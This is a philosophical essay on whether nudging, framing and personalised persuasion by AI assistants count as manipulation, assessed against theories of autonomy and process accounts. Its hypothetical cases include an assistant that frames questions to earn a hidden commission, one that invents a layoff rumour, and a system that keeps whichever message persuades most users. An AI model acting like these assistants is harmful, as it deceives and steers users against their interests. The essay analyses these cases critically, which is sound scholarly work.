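Teaching a person this skill doesn't require knowing what she truly prefers. She can even use it against whoever taught her. This matters because critics complain that nudging relies on benevolent choice architects, as Herzog and Hertwig note in *Boosting*. In *Misconceptions about nudges*, Sunstein replies that many nudges also educate, such as calorie labels and warnings about risks. The boundary between nudging and teaching is blurred, but a default that enrols people in a health plan teaches them nothing about health plans.

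Even so, a choice architect can steer people by deciding which skill to teach. An assistant could teach the user with two job offers to compare hourly pay. Assuming eight-hour days, the better-paid job pays $90,000 ÷ 2,080 hours, or about $43 an hour, and the job with free Fridays pays $75,000 ÷ 1,664 hours, or about $45. Or it could teach her to add up differences over time, which would show that $15,000 a year comes to $150,000 in ten years. Both calculations are correct and worth knowing, but comparing hourly pay makes the free Fridays look attractive, while the ten-year total makes the higher salary look better. Teaching her both would be fairer, and she would still have to decide how much each one matters.

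Sugden would instead judge institutions by the opportunities they give people to make mutually beneficial deals. Collins (2018), in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, explains that Sugden defines opportunity independently of what people prefer, so it doesn't matter whether their preferences are consistent. Sugden still objects to firms that make their prices needlessly complicated, advertise bargains they barely stock, or demand an answer before customers have had time to think. His remedies keep the offers available; for example, the law could make firms state the combined price of a printer and its cartridges, or give customers a cooling-off period after a rushed purchase. He would also accept calorie counts on menus, and wouldn't consider them a failure if people kept ordering the same food.

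This suggests a rule that an AI assistant shouldn't make it harder for people to find, compare or use their options. An assistant that highlights an energy supplier's low monthly charge and leaves out the total cost would break the rule. The surgeon's case is harder because her patient can accept or refuse the operation whichever figure she mentions, and can easily work out the other figure. If her choice of frame is manipulative, it isn't because she has taken an opportunity away.

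### An assistant that adapts to one person

Most of the literature on nudging concerns choices presented the same way to many people, such as on a form or at a cafeteria counter. Among the test cases at the start of his book *Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein includes a platform's AI that learns which videos each user is most likely to click on and builds an individual feed to keep that user engaged. A conversational assistant can also change how it presents choices from one sentence to the next, so Kanwal and Tran's point that asking about a preference helps to form it may apply many times in a single conversation.

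This flexibility weakens the excuse that some steering is unavoidable. A cafeteria has only one counter, so the director has to put the same dish first for everybody. An assistant can easily ask the user about the two jobs in both ways, change the order and show her where her answers disagree. It will still influence her, but it isn't limited to one question. And if it has learned from earlier conversations that questions about money sway this user, its influence is even less like an accident.

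Approval after the event also becomes weaker evidence. In the health plan example, 50 of the undecided employees were unhappy with whichever plan they got. An adaptive system could find out what bothered each of them and keep describing the plan's other merits until they approved of it. Their approval would then partly result from the influence it was meant to test. Sunstein recognises the general danger and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero comes to love Big Brother. Thomas at least had the chance to come across a website with the opposite frame, whereas a patient who asks the same assistant for a second opinion might never see one.

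Publicity is also harder to achieve. Employees can compare their enrolment forms, but when an assistant words things differently for each user, even a perceptive user sees only her own version. A company could announce that its assistant personalises its answers, but this would not help users notice when the personalisation is influencing them. Loewenstein and colleagues provide a better model. In their experiment, they warned participants that others had received the opposite default. An assistant could similarly show a user how it would have worded the question for someone else.

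The experiments on disclosure are only a rough guide for AI assistants. The researchers usually fixed each default in advance and didn't change it if a participant became suspicious, whereas an assistant could notice the suspicion and try something else. But conversation is also well suited to the exercise that helped people in Steffel and colleagues' experiments, because an assistant can ask the user what appeals to her about each option before making any recommendation.

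### Judging the paid assistant

The assistant that earns a commission from the better-paying employer fails only the disclosure standard, because it conceals its commission and its reason for asking about pay. The user would probably be content with either job, so she may well be better off as judged by herself. She can also refuse easily, since both offers remain open. The assistant that warns her about the effects of the two questions passes.

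Disclosure is the wrong test for manipulation, however. The unpaid assistant in the original case asks one question in good faith without disclosing its effect, and few people would call it manipulative. A paid assistant could disclose its commission, explain how the question about pay tends to influence people, and ask it anyway. If people respond to questions as they do to defaults, the user would be almost as likely as without the disclosure to take the job that earns the commission.

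It is sensible for an assistant to follow the ethics of nudging by disclosing any commission, asking the question both ways, and letting the user say what attracts her to each job before she decides. As a definition of manipulation, though, the ethics of nudging would count a careless adviser as manipulative but not a salesman who is candid about his motives. The paid assistant chose its question because of the commission, and these conditions require at most that it admit this.

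## Autonomy as a standard for AI

An AI assistant that earns a commission can admit its motives and still steer a user towards the job that earns it the commission. The user might complain that the decision was supposed to be hers. Theories of autonomy try to explain what makes a decision someone's own.

Autonomy means governing one's choices by motives that are, in the relevant sense, one's own. *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Prunkl, 2022) distinguishes authenticity, or whether a person's beliefs, values and motives are really theirs, from agency, or whether they have meaningful options to act on. The user can take either job whatever the assistant asks, so any threat the assistant poses to her autonomy is a threat to her authenticity.

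Nobody chooses everything that shapes their motives. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains, every theory of autonomy tries to distinguish influences that undermine self-government from those that merely play a part in it. Philosophers agree that brainwashing and addiction can undermine self-government, but they disagree about why.

### Four accounts of motives that are one's own

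Harry Frankfurt's account starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. An addict may crave a drug and also want not to act on the craving. If she takes the drug anyway, she acts on a motive she rejects. By this standard, an influence undermines autonomy when it gets people to act on motives they don't want to act on, as when a student keeps going back to a game she wishes she could stop playing because of how it is designed. But if the game also changed her so that she no longer wished to stop, it would not undermine her autonomy by this standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on a strict version of this kind of account it doesn't matter where a person's approval of her motives came from, so she could count as autonomous even if somebody had brainwashed her into approving of them.

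Gerald Dworkin tried to close this gap in *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981). He requires people to identify with their motives on reflection, through a process that meets certain procedural constraints. *Personal Autonomy* (Vice, 1999) quotes his later wording, that nobody may have influenced this process in ways that make it "in some way alien to the individual". Brainwashing someone into approval clearly breaks this rule, but it is less clear whether a well-chosen question does. If manipulation is one of the influences that make approval alien, we need to know what manipulation is before we can apply the rule.

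John Christman looks at how a motive came about. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the conditions Christman set out in 1991, which say roughly that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

1. she did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention;
2. her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection;
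3. her reflection was minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Christman later changed the first condition in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*. In the new version, a motive fails the condition if a person who knew its history would feel deeply alienated from the motive itself and want to reject and resist it. He imagines a revolutionary who discovers that she is devoted to her cause only because somebody once kidnapped and tortured her. If she would now disavow her devotion, it was not autonomous. A person who thinks her upbringing was too strict but accepts how she turned out meets the condition.

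This change affects the verdict on the paid assistant. Suppose the user takes the better-paid job and then learns why the assistant asked her about pay. She may be furious, and certain that she would have refused to answer had she known, but still be comfortable with her wish for a higher salary. The assistant then undermined her autonomy under the 1991 conditions but not under the later version.

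Joseph Raz holds that autonomous people need adequate mental abilities, a decent range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. He says coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation "perverts" the way they reach decisions. An influence can work by means other than argument without perverting decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation points out that graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, or dressing up for an interview, influence people without giving them much of a reason, and few would call either manipulative.

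### When the approval is constructed too

Frankfurt, Dworkin and Christman all rely on what a person approves of or would reject. But if she has never considered the matter, she has to form this attitude when somebody asks, just as she formed her preference between the jobs.

Suppose the user chose the higher salary after the question about pay. The assistant could then ask "Are you glad you worked out what your time is worth?" or "Are you comfortable letting a question about money decide this?" She might well say yes to the first and no to the second. An assistant that asked only the first could report that its users endorse their decisions. Prunkl recommends testing whether users endorse their decisions when they can reflect critically, instead of only observing what they do. That is an improvement, but if the company that built the assistant also writes the test questions, the users' approval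 may be another result of its influence.

If the user's answer depends on the wording, she has no settled attitude to her preference for the salary. On an account that requires positive approval, neither this preference nor one for free Fridays would be her own yet. Both would count as her own on an account that requires only the absence of rejection. Neither account gives her more reason to object to one of the assistant's questions than to the other.

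Philosophers have long debated the related regress of endorsement. If a desire is mine because I endorse it, something has to make that endorsement mine, and a further endorsement raises the same question. Frankfurt first replied that a person can end the series by committing herself decisively to one of her desires. Gary Watson objected that this is arbitrary, in a passage quoted in Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, and Frankfurt admitted that his notion of commitment was "terribly obscure". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he later appealed to satisfaction, meaning that a person feels no "restlessness or resistance" towards her motives. This ends the series because a lack of restlessness is not another attitude that needs endorsing. But Mary was satisfied in this sense with the health plan she got by default, and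 would have been just as satisfied with the other one.

Christman ends the series by requiring that nothing distorts a person's reflection so badly that the result is guaranteed. His examples include drugs that prevent concentration, intimidation, and an education that leaves little room for questions. Whether such a factor is present is a matter of fact, so this requirement needs no further approval. But the wording of a question rarely guarantees an answer and only makes one more likely, so the paid assistant's question would pass. If we tighten the condition to exclude anything that makes one answer more likely, both assistants' questions fail.

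The regress threatens only theories of autonomy in which every approval gets its authority from a higher one. Watson instead identifies a person's standpoint with her judgments about what is worth doing, which she can defend by giving reasons, without appealing to another desire. *In Defense of the Platonic Model* (Mitchell-Yellin 2014) defends Watson's view against the philosopher Sarah Buss, who had argued that theories based on endorsement face a vicious regress. Approval faces a more serious problem as a test for manipulation, even without a regress, because an assistant can shape the user's approval as well as her preference.

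### Making up one's mind

The best reply to the problem of construction is to stop looking for an existing attitude. When the user asks herself how much free Fridays matter to her, she may be deciding the answer rather than discovering it. Philosophers influenced by Kant, such as Christine Korsgaard, argue that we can't avoid doing this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they hold that a person can never settle what to do from the facts alone, because she has to decide how much those facts matter. They think this is true even if earlier causes determine her decision. Korsgaard also argues that people make themselves who they are through their choices, which she calls self-constitution.

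On this view, a preference can be someone's own even if she forms it in the moment, provided she bases it on reasons she accepts. Suppose the user chooses the higher-paying job because it would let her pay off her student loan in three years. She had not ranked the jobs before the assistant asked, but the loan is a real reason, she treats it as one, and she is willing to stand by her decision.

Christman reaches a similar position by considering how poorly people know themselves. They tend to take credit for their successes and blame their failures on circumstances, and they often mistake the causes of their emotions. Reflection can make things worse. In Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure*, Jude is plainly in love with his cousin but concludes on reflection that he is only concerned for her as a friend. If people needed accurate self-knowledge to speak for themselves, hardly anyone would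 qualify. Christman instead argues that citizens have the authority to speak for themselves because they take responsibility for the views they express. By committing to those views, they partly construct who they are.

This partly answers the argument from construction, since a person can govern herself without having had a preference beforehand. However, autonomy must require more than commitment. Otherwise, people in the choice blindness experiments would count as having freely made up their minds when they argued for answers that the researchers had secretly altered. Similarly, Shakespeare's Othello decides to kill his wife for reasons he accepts, most of which come from Iago's lies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats Othello as the author of his own actions despite his ignorance. That seems right, but he is also a standard example of a victim of manipulation.

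A further condition is necessary, and one candidate comes from Christman's model of public debate, in which participants are open to each other's reasons and speak sincerely and non-strategically. People in a strategic relationship instead treat each other as means to an outcome. Only the paid assistant treats the user this way, but we can establish that without knowing whether her resulting preference is her own.

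### Choices that change the chooser

The user's job may also change what she values. After five years of either free Fridays or the higher salary, she might find it absurd to trade what she has for the other. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit called some decisions "big" because they transform the person who makes them and are hard to reverse. She described a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had become boring after having theirs. He eventually had a child, became boring in the same way, and was happy.

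L. A. Paul adds that people can't know what some experiences will be like before having them, and that these experiences may change their preferences. She suggests that people deciding whether to have such an experience should ask whether they want to discover who they would become. Richard Pettigrew thinks they can still weigh their options by combining the values of their present and future selves.

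Suppose the user currently rates both jobs at 6 out of 10 and expects to rate whichever one she takes at 9 once she has settled in. If she gives her present and future selves equal weight, each job scores (6 + 9) ÷ 2 = 7.5, so she is still undecided. If she learns that people in the better-paid job usually end up rating it at 7, its score falls to 6.5 and she has a reason to take the other. An assistant could help her a great deal by truthfully telling her this. It could also steer her towards one job by describing only the happiest people in it, or by encouraging her to give more weight to her future self if that favours the job.

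Changing someone deeply is therefore not manipulation in itself, and their approval afterwards doesn't rule manipulation out. The new father's happiness shows that he adapted well, but he would presumably have been just as happy if his friends had tricked him into having a child.

### Asking people how they want to be influenced

A more practical proposal is to find out which kinds of influence people accept. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) argues that AI systems should take two kinds of preference into account. A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have, such as wishing one enjoyed exercise. A preference-change preference is a preference about how one's preferences may be altered. For example, a person might want to like classical music and be glad to learn to like it by listening, but refuse to be made to like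 it through subliminal messages.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, apply these ideas to the systems that choose what people watch or read online. They argue that such systems shouldn't be barred from ever changing preferences, because some users welcome the change. One of the two researchers, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. If a system could predict how a recommendation would affect someone's preferences, it could request consent first, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let them say whether those are right.

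This gives the undecided user some protection that she would not have if an AI could manipulate her only by moving her away from a true preference between the jobs. She may have no preference between them and still firmly oppose advisers choosing their questions to earn a hidden commission. The third step of the argument from construction, that there is nothing to move her away from, does not account for preferences about how she is advised.

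But people may construct these preferences too. Franklin and colleagues acknowledge that people often resolve conflicts between their preferences differently depending on the framing, although people also seem to want to be consistent. Imagine that a company asks users whether its assistant may "explain things in the way that works best for you". Many would agree, but they might refuse if the company asked whether it may "learn which wording gets you to say yes", even though both descriptions could refer to the same software. The company could also make consent the default, and given the whipped cream experiment, we should expect many people to accept it.

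Ashton and Franklin think that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but concede that a system could set out to change the meta-preferences and then "legitimately" change the rest. They leave open how easy this would be. The experiment on care near death gives some indirect support for stability, since defaults affected people's choices about dialysis but had no clear effect on their overall goal. By analogy, people's general objection to hidden commissions may be quite firm even if their views about personalised wording are not. Systems should probably rely on the firmer preferences and check the others by asking about them in more than one way.

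Even if people's preferences about how their preferences change were stable, an AI system could learn from them only which influences a person would welcome, and some unwelcome influences are honest. Someone might have a firm wish never to hear arguments against her religion. A friend who ignored this wish and calmly presented good evidence would be changing her beliefs in a way she rejects, which may be rude but isn't manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about people who keep offering rational arguments after being told that the arguments are unwelcome. Conversely, someone who enjoys flattery may agree to it and still buy things because of it that she otherwise wouldn't have bought.

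### Buss's objection

Buss argues that any duty people have not to manipulate or deceive one another has little to do with the value of autonomy. Her argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, has two parts. First, manipulation doesn't take away a person's ability to choose, and the manipulator usually needs her to use it. Second, an autonomous person would not necessarily refuse to be manipulated. Manipulation is common and often harmless or even valuable, as in courtship, where people try to make someone fall in love with them.

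Whether the first part succeeds depends on what autonomy means. Darwall's *Value of Autonomy* distinguishes several senses. In one, people are autonomous whenever their behaviour is a genuine action attributable to them. As Buss says, manipulated people are usually autonomous in this sense. In others, people are autonomous when they act on their most cherished values or on the reasons they believe are weightiest. An adviser's lies can prevent someone from achieving what she values even if they leave her free to choose, and the encyclopedia's entry suggests that this reduces one form of autonomy.

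This reply works better for lies than for the questions about pay and time, because whichever job the user chooses, she acts on something she values. Buss's objection is therefore strongest when people construct their preferences, because an influence can then determine what they choose without leading them to act against their values.

The second part of the argument is less convincing as applied to an AI adviser. People who are courting expect each other to try to make a good impression, and some may enjoy it. A defender of autonomy can say that an autonomous person would consent to this, and that it is not wrongful manipulation. Greenspan suggests that autonomy is less central in small-scale personal relationships, though it still places important constraints on them. But the user went to the assistant for help with a decision, so she has no reason to expect or welcome an attempt to win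 her over. Martin and Strudler also reject Buss's view in *Much Ado About Truth*, and suggest that when deception is wrong, it is wrong because it violates autonomy.

A harder case for defenders of autonomy is manipulation that supports it. Suppose Tonya has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving tries to stop her by exaggerating how much her friends would despise her for returning. He seems to be protecting her own decision, and she may thank him later. Many people would still think he manipulates her, and that it would have been better to help her in some other way.

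One response is that Irving briefly undermines Tonya's autonomy in order to strengthen it overall. Massimo Renzo argues that Irving imposes his own end on Tonya, which is that she achieve her goal, and does not treat her as free to choose whether to pursue it. Renzo's response seems better because it also covers the case in which Tonya has genuinely changed her mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can govern themselves while abandoning their earlier plans, and Irving's exaggeration would work equally well whether Tonya had made a considered decision or was having a moment of weakness.

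It would matter if Tonya had asked Irving beforehand to do whatever it took to keep her from going back. An AI assistant with the same instructions would be acting on her preference-change preference, which might justify a lot of nagging. It is harder to say whether it would justify lying, since she might have meant only that the assistant should be persistent.

### Whether the paid assistant violates her autonomy

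Autonomy is a better standard than departure from a true preference for judging the assistant that invents a rumour of layoffs. If the user found out about the lie, she would probably disown a preference based on it.

The unpaid assistant had to ask her something and had no stake in the answer, so she would have little reason to resist its question even after learning how it affected her. The assistant that warns her about both questions does more for her autonomy, because she can decide knowing that the wording might sway her.

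Most people in her position would object to the paid assistant's reason for asking about pay. If she is one of them, the assistant violates her autonomy under Christman's 1991 conditions and goes against her preferences about how her preferences change. Under his later version, the assistant violates her autonomy only if she would also want to disown her wish for the higher salary.

Suppose a second user wouldn't mind a hidden commission, because she thinks everybody has something to sell. The assistant asks her the same question for the same reason, and she takes the same job. By the standard of autonomy, the assistant manipulates the first user but not the second, even though it treated them the same way.

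## Accounts that judge the process of influence

On a process account, whether an influence is manipulative depends on how it works rather than on the choice it produces. Whether the paid assistant manipulates users therefore needn't depend on how each of them feels about hidden commissions.

Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, supports this approach by varying the story of Othello, whom Iago tricks into believing that his wife Desdemona has been unfaithful. If Othello had got the same false belief from a bad dream, the result would have been just as tragic, but nobody would have manipulated him. If Desdemona had been unfaithful, Othello's belief would have been true, but he could still have complained about how Iago led him to it.

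If manipulation depends on the process of influence, a person with no earlier preference can still be manipulated. But a process account can rely indirectly on a true preference. If it describes manipulation as causing mistakes or exploiting weaknesses, we may need to know what the person truly prefers to tell what counts as a mistake or a weakness.

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities in how they decide. They call an influence covert if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. The paid assistant fits this description because the user doesn't know that a question about money favours the higher salary, or that the assistant asked it for that reason.

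Guilt trips and nagging are harder to fit in. A teenager who asks for a new phone every evening hides neither the influence nor its purpose. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, describes an equally open case from Joel Rudinow. Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him for the night, and the admitting officer refuses. Smith says he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the clinic will have to take him, and half an hour later the police bring him back. The officer knows what Smith has done but has to admit him anyway.

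Jongepier and Klenk (2022) discuss several replies in *Online manipulation*. Open pressure may be a mild form of coercion. Manipulation may only require that the manipulator tries to hide the influence, even if the other person notices it. Or people may know in the abstract that a website is designed to influence them but lose sight of this while they are absorbed in it. The last two replies help with websites but not with the teenager, who isn't trying to hide anything. Calling nagging coercion keeps the definition intact, but a parent can easily refuse to buy a phone, so the nagging doesn't seem coercive.

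Some influences are hidden from everybody. Suppose a careers website lists salaries above working hours because its designer copied the layout of an older page. Neither the designer nor the visitors realise that the order affects what people choose. If hidden influence were always manipulation, this page would be manipulative, and so would a page with the opposite order. Susser and colleagues can avoid this result because the designer isn't targeting anyone's vulnerabilities.

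This definition depends on what counts as a vulnerability. If a vulnerability is a tendency to make the wrong choice, the definition still assumes that the person has a true preference. It avoids that assumption if a vulnerability is a tendency to respond to something that is no reason for choosing either option, such as the order of a list. The second reading works better for people who construct their preferences, but it makes nearly everyone vulnerable nearly all the time.

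A company could also escape the definition too easily, by having its assistant announce its method. The assistant would then no longer count as manipulating anyone, even if just as many users made the choice that earned the commission. In the experiments on defaults, telling people about the influence did little to weaken it.

### Tricks and mistakes

Another approach starts from lying, which is an attempt to give someone a false belief. In 1996 Robert Noggle extended this idea to other states of mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a belief falls short of its ideal when it is false, an emotion when it doesn't suit the situation, and attention when a person focuses on something less relevant to the choice. On his account, manipulating people means trying to make them fall short of these ideals, as the manipulator understands them.

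This account correctly counts the assistant that invents a rumour of layoffs as manipulative. The lie gives the user a false belief about the layoffs, and that belief is false whatever she prefers.

Mistakes of attention are harder to identify. The question about pay makes the user think more about money, but we cannot say she thinks about it too much without knowing how much it matters to her compared with free Fridays, and she has not settled that. We can identify a mistake only in more extreme cases, such as when the assistant gets her to forget altogether that she wants to be at home while her children are small. For smaller shifts of attention, the account needs a true preference to establish where the mistake begins.

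Noggle's appeal to the manipulator's own ideals helps only if the assistant has a view about how this user should weigh pay against her time. If it thinks she should give more weight to her time, and asks about pay to stop her from doing so, it is manipulating her by its own standards. A system with no such view isn't trying to make her fall short of anything. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk raises a similar problem about a school cafeteria manager who puts healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it. The manager wants them to eat salad and isn't trying to make them choose badly.

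Anne Barnhill adds that the person must fall short in a way that is typically against their self-interest, or probably is in the present context. This condition makes the undecided user harder to protect, since neither job is against her interests.

Noggle's newer version, from 2025, defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. It covers pressure by treating giving in as akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement. A parent who thinks a child shouldn't have a phone, but buys one to stop the nagging, makes this kind of mistake. But suppose the paid assistant messages the undecided user every hour until she accepts the better-paid job. She hadn't judged that she should turn it down, so accepting it doesn't go against her judgement. If she had judged that she should take a week to decide, the pressure did induce akrasia, but the definition doesn't cover pressure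 on a user who had no such plan.

Some pressure also works without the target making any mistake. Klenk imagines a husband who tells his wife he will hurt himself unless she eats the food he has cooked. If she believes him, eating it may be the most sensible thing to do.

### Interfering with people's reasons

Perhaps whether an influence is manipulative depends on whether it helps or hinders people in responding to reasons. According to the encyclopedia, Massimo Renzo (2025) holds that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond adequately to their reasons for action. Manipulators want people either to fail to do what they have reason to do, or to do it for the wrong reason. The encyclopedia objects that we can't evaluate such accounts until we know whether "reasons" refers to the reasons a person already accepts or to whatever reasons there are, whether or not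 the person cares about them.

*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin 2014) describes a ninety-year-old patient with at most six months to live who demands an expensive treatment for an ailment that isn't threatening her life. Her doctor has already decided not to provide it, because someone younger would benefit more. To avoid upsetting her, he tells her that 10 percent of patients don't survive the treatment, rather than that 90 percent do, and she "refuses" it.

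If we go by the patient's own reasons, the doctor has undermined her reasoning, because she firmly believes that any treatment that might extend her life is worth having. But this explanation depends on a preference she already had. If the doctor used the same frame for the same purpose with a second patient, who had no settled view about whether such treatments are worthwhile, we couldn't say that it led her away from what her values support. If we go by all the reasons there are, whether or not the patient accepts them, the fact that a younger patient would benefit more may count against treating either woman, and the doctor may have led both to the right answer.

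Renzo can still object that the patients reached that answer for the wrong reason. This part of his account is especially useful when the options are hard to compare. The user may have good reasons for each job, with neither set stronger than the other. Nobody can then get her to take the job she has less reason to take. But an assistant can still make her respond badly to reasons, by getting her to act on one that doesn't exist, such as the layoffs, or by stopping her from considering one that does.

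The paid assistant's question is a borderline case. The higher salary is a real reason to take the job, so a user who takes it for the salary isn't acting for the wrong reason. To call the question manipulative, we would have to show that it kept her from considering her free time properly, but it may only have made her think of the money first.

Gorin also argues that people can manipulate others using only good reasons. In one of his examples, a man plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months, and spends those months giving you sensible advice and sound arguments so that you will believe it. He then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. You had good reason to take his advice, but if you later read about the plan in his journal, you could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you. One could reply that he tricked you by misleading you about his motives, but the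 arguments themselves were sound. He gave them because they would work, and Gorin points out that good reasons can work as well as bad ones.

### Choosing whatever works

Klenk builds an account on this observation. He holds that manipulators choose a method of influence because it is effective, not because it reveals reasons to the other person. A method reveals reasons if it makes people more likely to recognise their reasons and act on them. Klenk calls indifference to revealing reasons carelessness or negligence, though a manipulator who is careless in this sense may still plan carefully. Iago, for example, planned his deception in detail but didn't care whether Othello had any real reason to be jealous. Klenk compares manipulation to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true.

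Klenk tests for carelessness by asking whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons. He also requires the method to actually reveal reasons, and he counts anyone who fails either requirement as manipulating. The second requirement seems too strict, because an adviser who sincerely tries to explain a pension but uses a confusing chart would fail it, and we would normally call her unclear, not manipulative. The rest of this section therefore uses only the first test.

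That test fits systems that select whatever works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recruitment company's assistant tries three openings on 1,000 undecided users each:

- After a table comparing pay, hours and prospects, 480 users take the better-paid job.
- After the question about how much pay they would give up for free time, 560 take it.
- After a remark that ambitious people rarely regret a higher salary, 610 take it.

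The system keeps the remark and drops the others. It has no plan to deceive anybody and no view about how users should weigh money against time. It compares only the three totals, so whether an opening reveals reasons doesn't affect its choice. That makes it careless in Klenk's sense, whether or not it has intentions of its own.

If the table had persuaded 620 users, the system would have kept it, but the system would still have been careless. Users couldn't rely on getting the table, because the system would replace it as soon as another opening brought in more acceptances. This is why even an accurate table can count as manipulative, odd as that may seem. A company could avoid the charge of manipulation by first ruling out every opening that doesn't help users understand the jobs, and only then comparing how well the others work.

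Klenk also points out that his test can be modelled causally, since it depends on what the influencer would have done in other circumstances. This is often difficult to find out about a person. With an AI system, an auditor could replace a message that explains the options well with one that persuades as many people but explains nothing, and see whether the system uses the replacement.

The account doesn't depend on the user having a true preference. Her reasons for taking either job include facts about pay and hours, and her settled wish for more of both. An assistant can choose its words to make these reasons clear without assuming that they favour either job.

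The main difficulty is that the account is too broad. It seems to count as manipulation both dressing up for an interview and smiling at a clerk to get better service (an example from Cohen's *An Elusive Concept*, 2025), since people do these things because they are effective. Klenk accepts that lovers and the parents of small children manipulate all the time, and says that whether this is wrong depends on what people owe each other in that setting. Jongepier and Klenk leave open whether careless influence should count as manipulation where nobody owes this kind of care. This question hardly applies to advisers, because people go to them for help in understanding their own reasons.

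### A concept without a sharp boundary

Cohen suspects that no definition of manipulation will work, since every one seems to have counterexamples. He treats manipulation as a cluster concept, in which several features count towards manipulation but none is necessary. The encyclopedia's list of these features includes getting into someone's head, exploiting psychological weaknesses, lacking transparency, having effects the person doesn't want, and departing from what people would expect in the situation. It also includes an intention to operate the person like a mechanism, a metaphor that Cohen considers essential to the concept. Influences can be more or less manipulative, depending on how many of the features they have and to what degree.

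The argument from construction doesn't weaken this view, because under it an influence can be manipulative without moving people away from what they truly prefer. The paid assistant's question exploits a known weakness, isn't transparent, and isn't what people expect from an adviser. The unpaid assistant's question has fewer of these features.

However, without a sharp boundary, two people who agree on every fact about an assistant may still disagree about whether it manipulates its users, because one cares more about transparency and the other about the exploitation of weaknesses. A company couldn't be sure in advance that it was complying with a rule against manipulation. Jongepier and Klenk add that if no single feature is present in every case, there can't be a single moral reason against all manipulation. We would have to work out separately why it is wrong to exploit a weakness and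 why it is wrong to hide things from someone.

These losses may be tolerable. Jongepier and Klenk note that mountains have no sharp boundary either, yet geologists still study them. Sunstein argues that a legal right against manipulation needs only an approximate definition, which identifies the forms that governments should regulate.

### Building a preference defensibly

Decision researchers ask how people ought to construct a preference, and they treat a preference as worth relying on if the person built it by a transparent and defensible procedure.

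The idea developed partly from surveys that ask how much people would pay to protect the environment. Slovic describes an experiment in which many participants chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer. Such reversals occurred in 41 percent of cases. Robin Gregory, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that survey designers should work like architects, who help people build "a defensible expression of value", rather than like archaeologists, who uncover what is already there.

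They recommend multi-attribute utility theory, which divides a decision into separate considerations, weights each by how much it matters to the person, and combines the results. Suppose the user with two job offers also cares about how interesting the work is. She scores each job from 0 to 100 on each consideration and gives interest a weight of 20 percent. When the assistant asks about the other weights in terms of money, she gives pay 50 percent and free time 30 percent. When it asks in terms of days off, she gives pay 35 percent and free time 45 percent.

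| | Pay | Free time | Interest | Total with the money question | Total with the days question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better-paid job | 100 | 0 | 40 | 50 + 0 + 8 = 58 | 35 + 0 + 8 = 43 |
| Job with free Fridays | 0 | 100 | 70 | 0 + 30 + 14 = 44 | 0 + 45 + 14 = 59 |

The method shows her that the answer depends on the weight she gives pay, and that the higher total switches from one job to the other when this weight reaches 43 percent. It doesn't discover which job she truly prefers. An assistant working as an architect would show her both totals and let her think about that weight. If she then decides that paying off her student loan justifies a weight of 50 percent, she has a preference she can explain and defend, though she could also have defended 35 percent. Slovic accepts this, and writes that quite different justifications could be equally legitimate if people have derived them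 thoughtfully.

In his work on informed consent, Douglas MacLean criticises the model of shared decision making, in which the physician supplies information and counsel and the patient has primary responsibility for the decision. The model protects the physician from the charge of imposing a treatment, but MacLean thinks it is indefensible if the physician is helping to construct what the patient wants. He calls for a more involved and interactive process, but offers no simple rules for conducting it.

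Slovic suggests that patients and physicians develop a rationale for the decision, which might protect the patient from regret. This is sensible advice, but a rationale can also make a patient content with whichever treatment the physician had in mind. In the choice blindness experiments, people who argued for a position that researchers had secretly given them moved further towards it.

The constructive standard also applies to preferences rather than influences. A user who decides in a hurry on her own may fall well short of it even though no one manipulated her. An account of manipulation based on this standard would have to specify what an influencer must do to spoil the procedure, and an influencer can spoil it without breaking any visible rule.

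### True statements, selected for their effect

An assistant could follow such a procedure perfectly and still steer the user toward a particular choice. Suppose it has ten relevant facts about the two jobs, five supporting each, and tells the user only the five that support the better-paid job. Every statement is true and relevant, and she reasons from them without error. This is a serious objection to any account based only on the quality of the reasons people receive.

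Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, examines a more sympathetic version. Anna is trying to convince Bob of her views on abortion. She leaves out some facts about fetal development that he would probably take as evidence against her views, because she thinks he would be wrong to do so. Breakey calls this rational manipulation. It requires that Anna sincerely believes her conclusion is true and justified, and that Bob has no compelling reason to expect her to hold anything back. Breakey argues that Anna wrongs Bob by deciding for him what he may take into account. Bob's new belief is also fragile, because he may abandon it, and stop trusting Anna, when he learns what she left out.

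Klenk's account might clear Anna of manipulation, since she chooses her arguments partly because she thinks they reveal the reasons that matter. If Breakey is right, people can manipulate others because they care too much about getting them to the right answer, as well as through carelessness.

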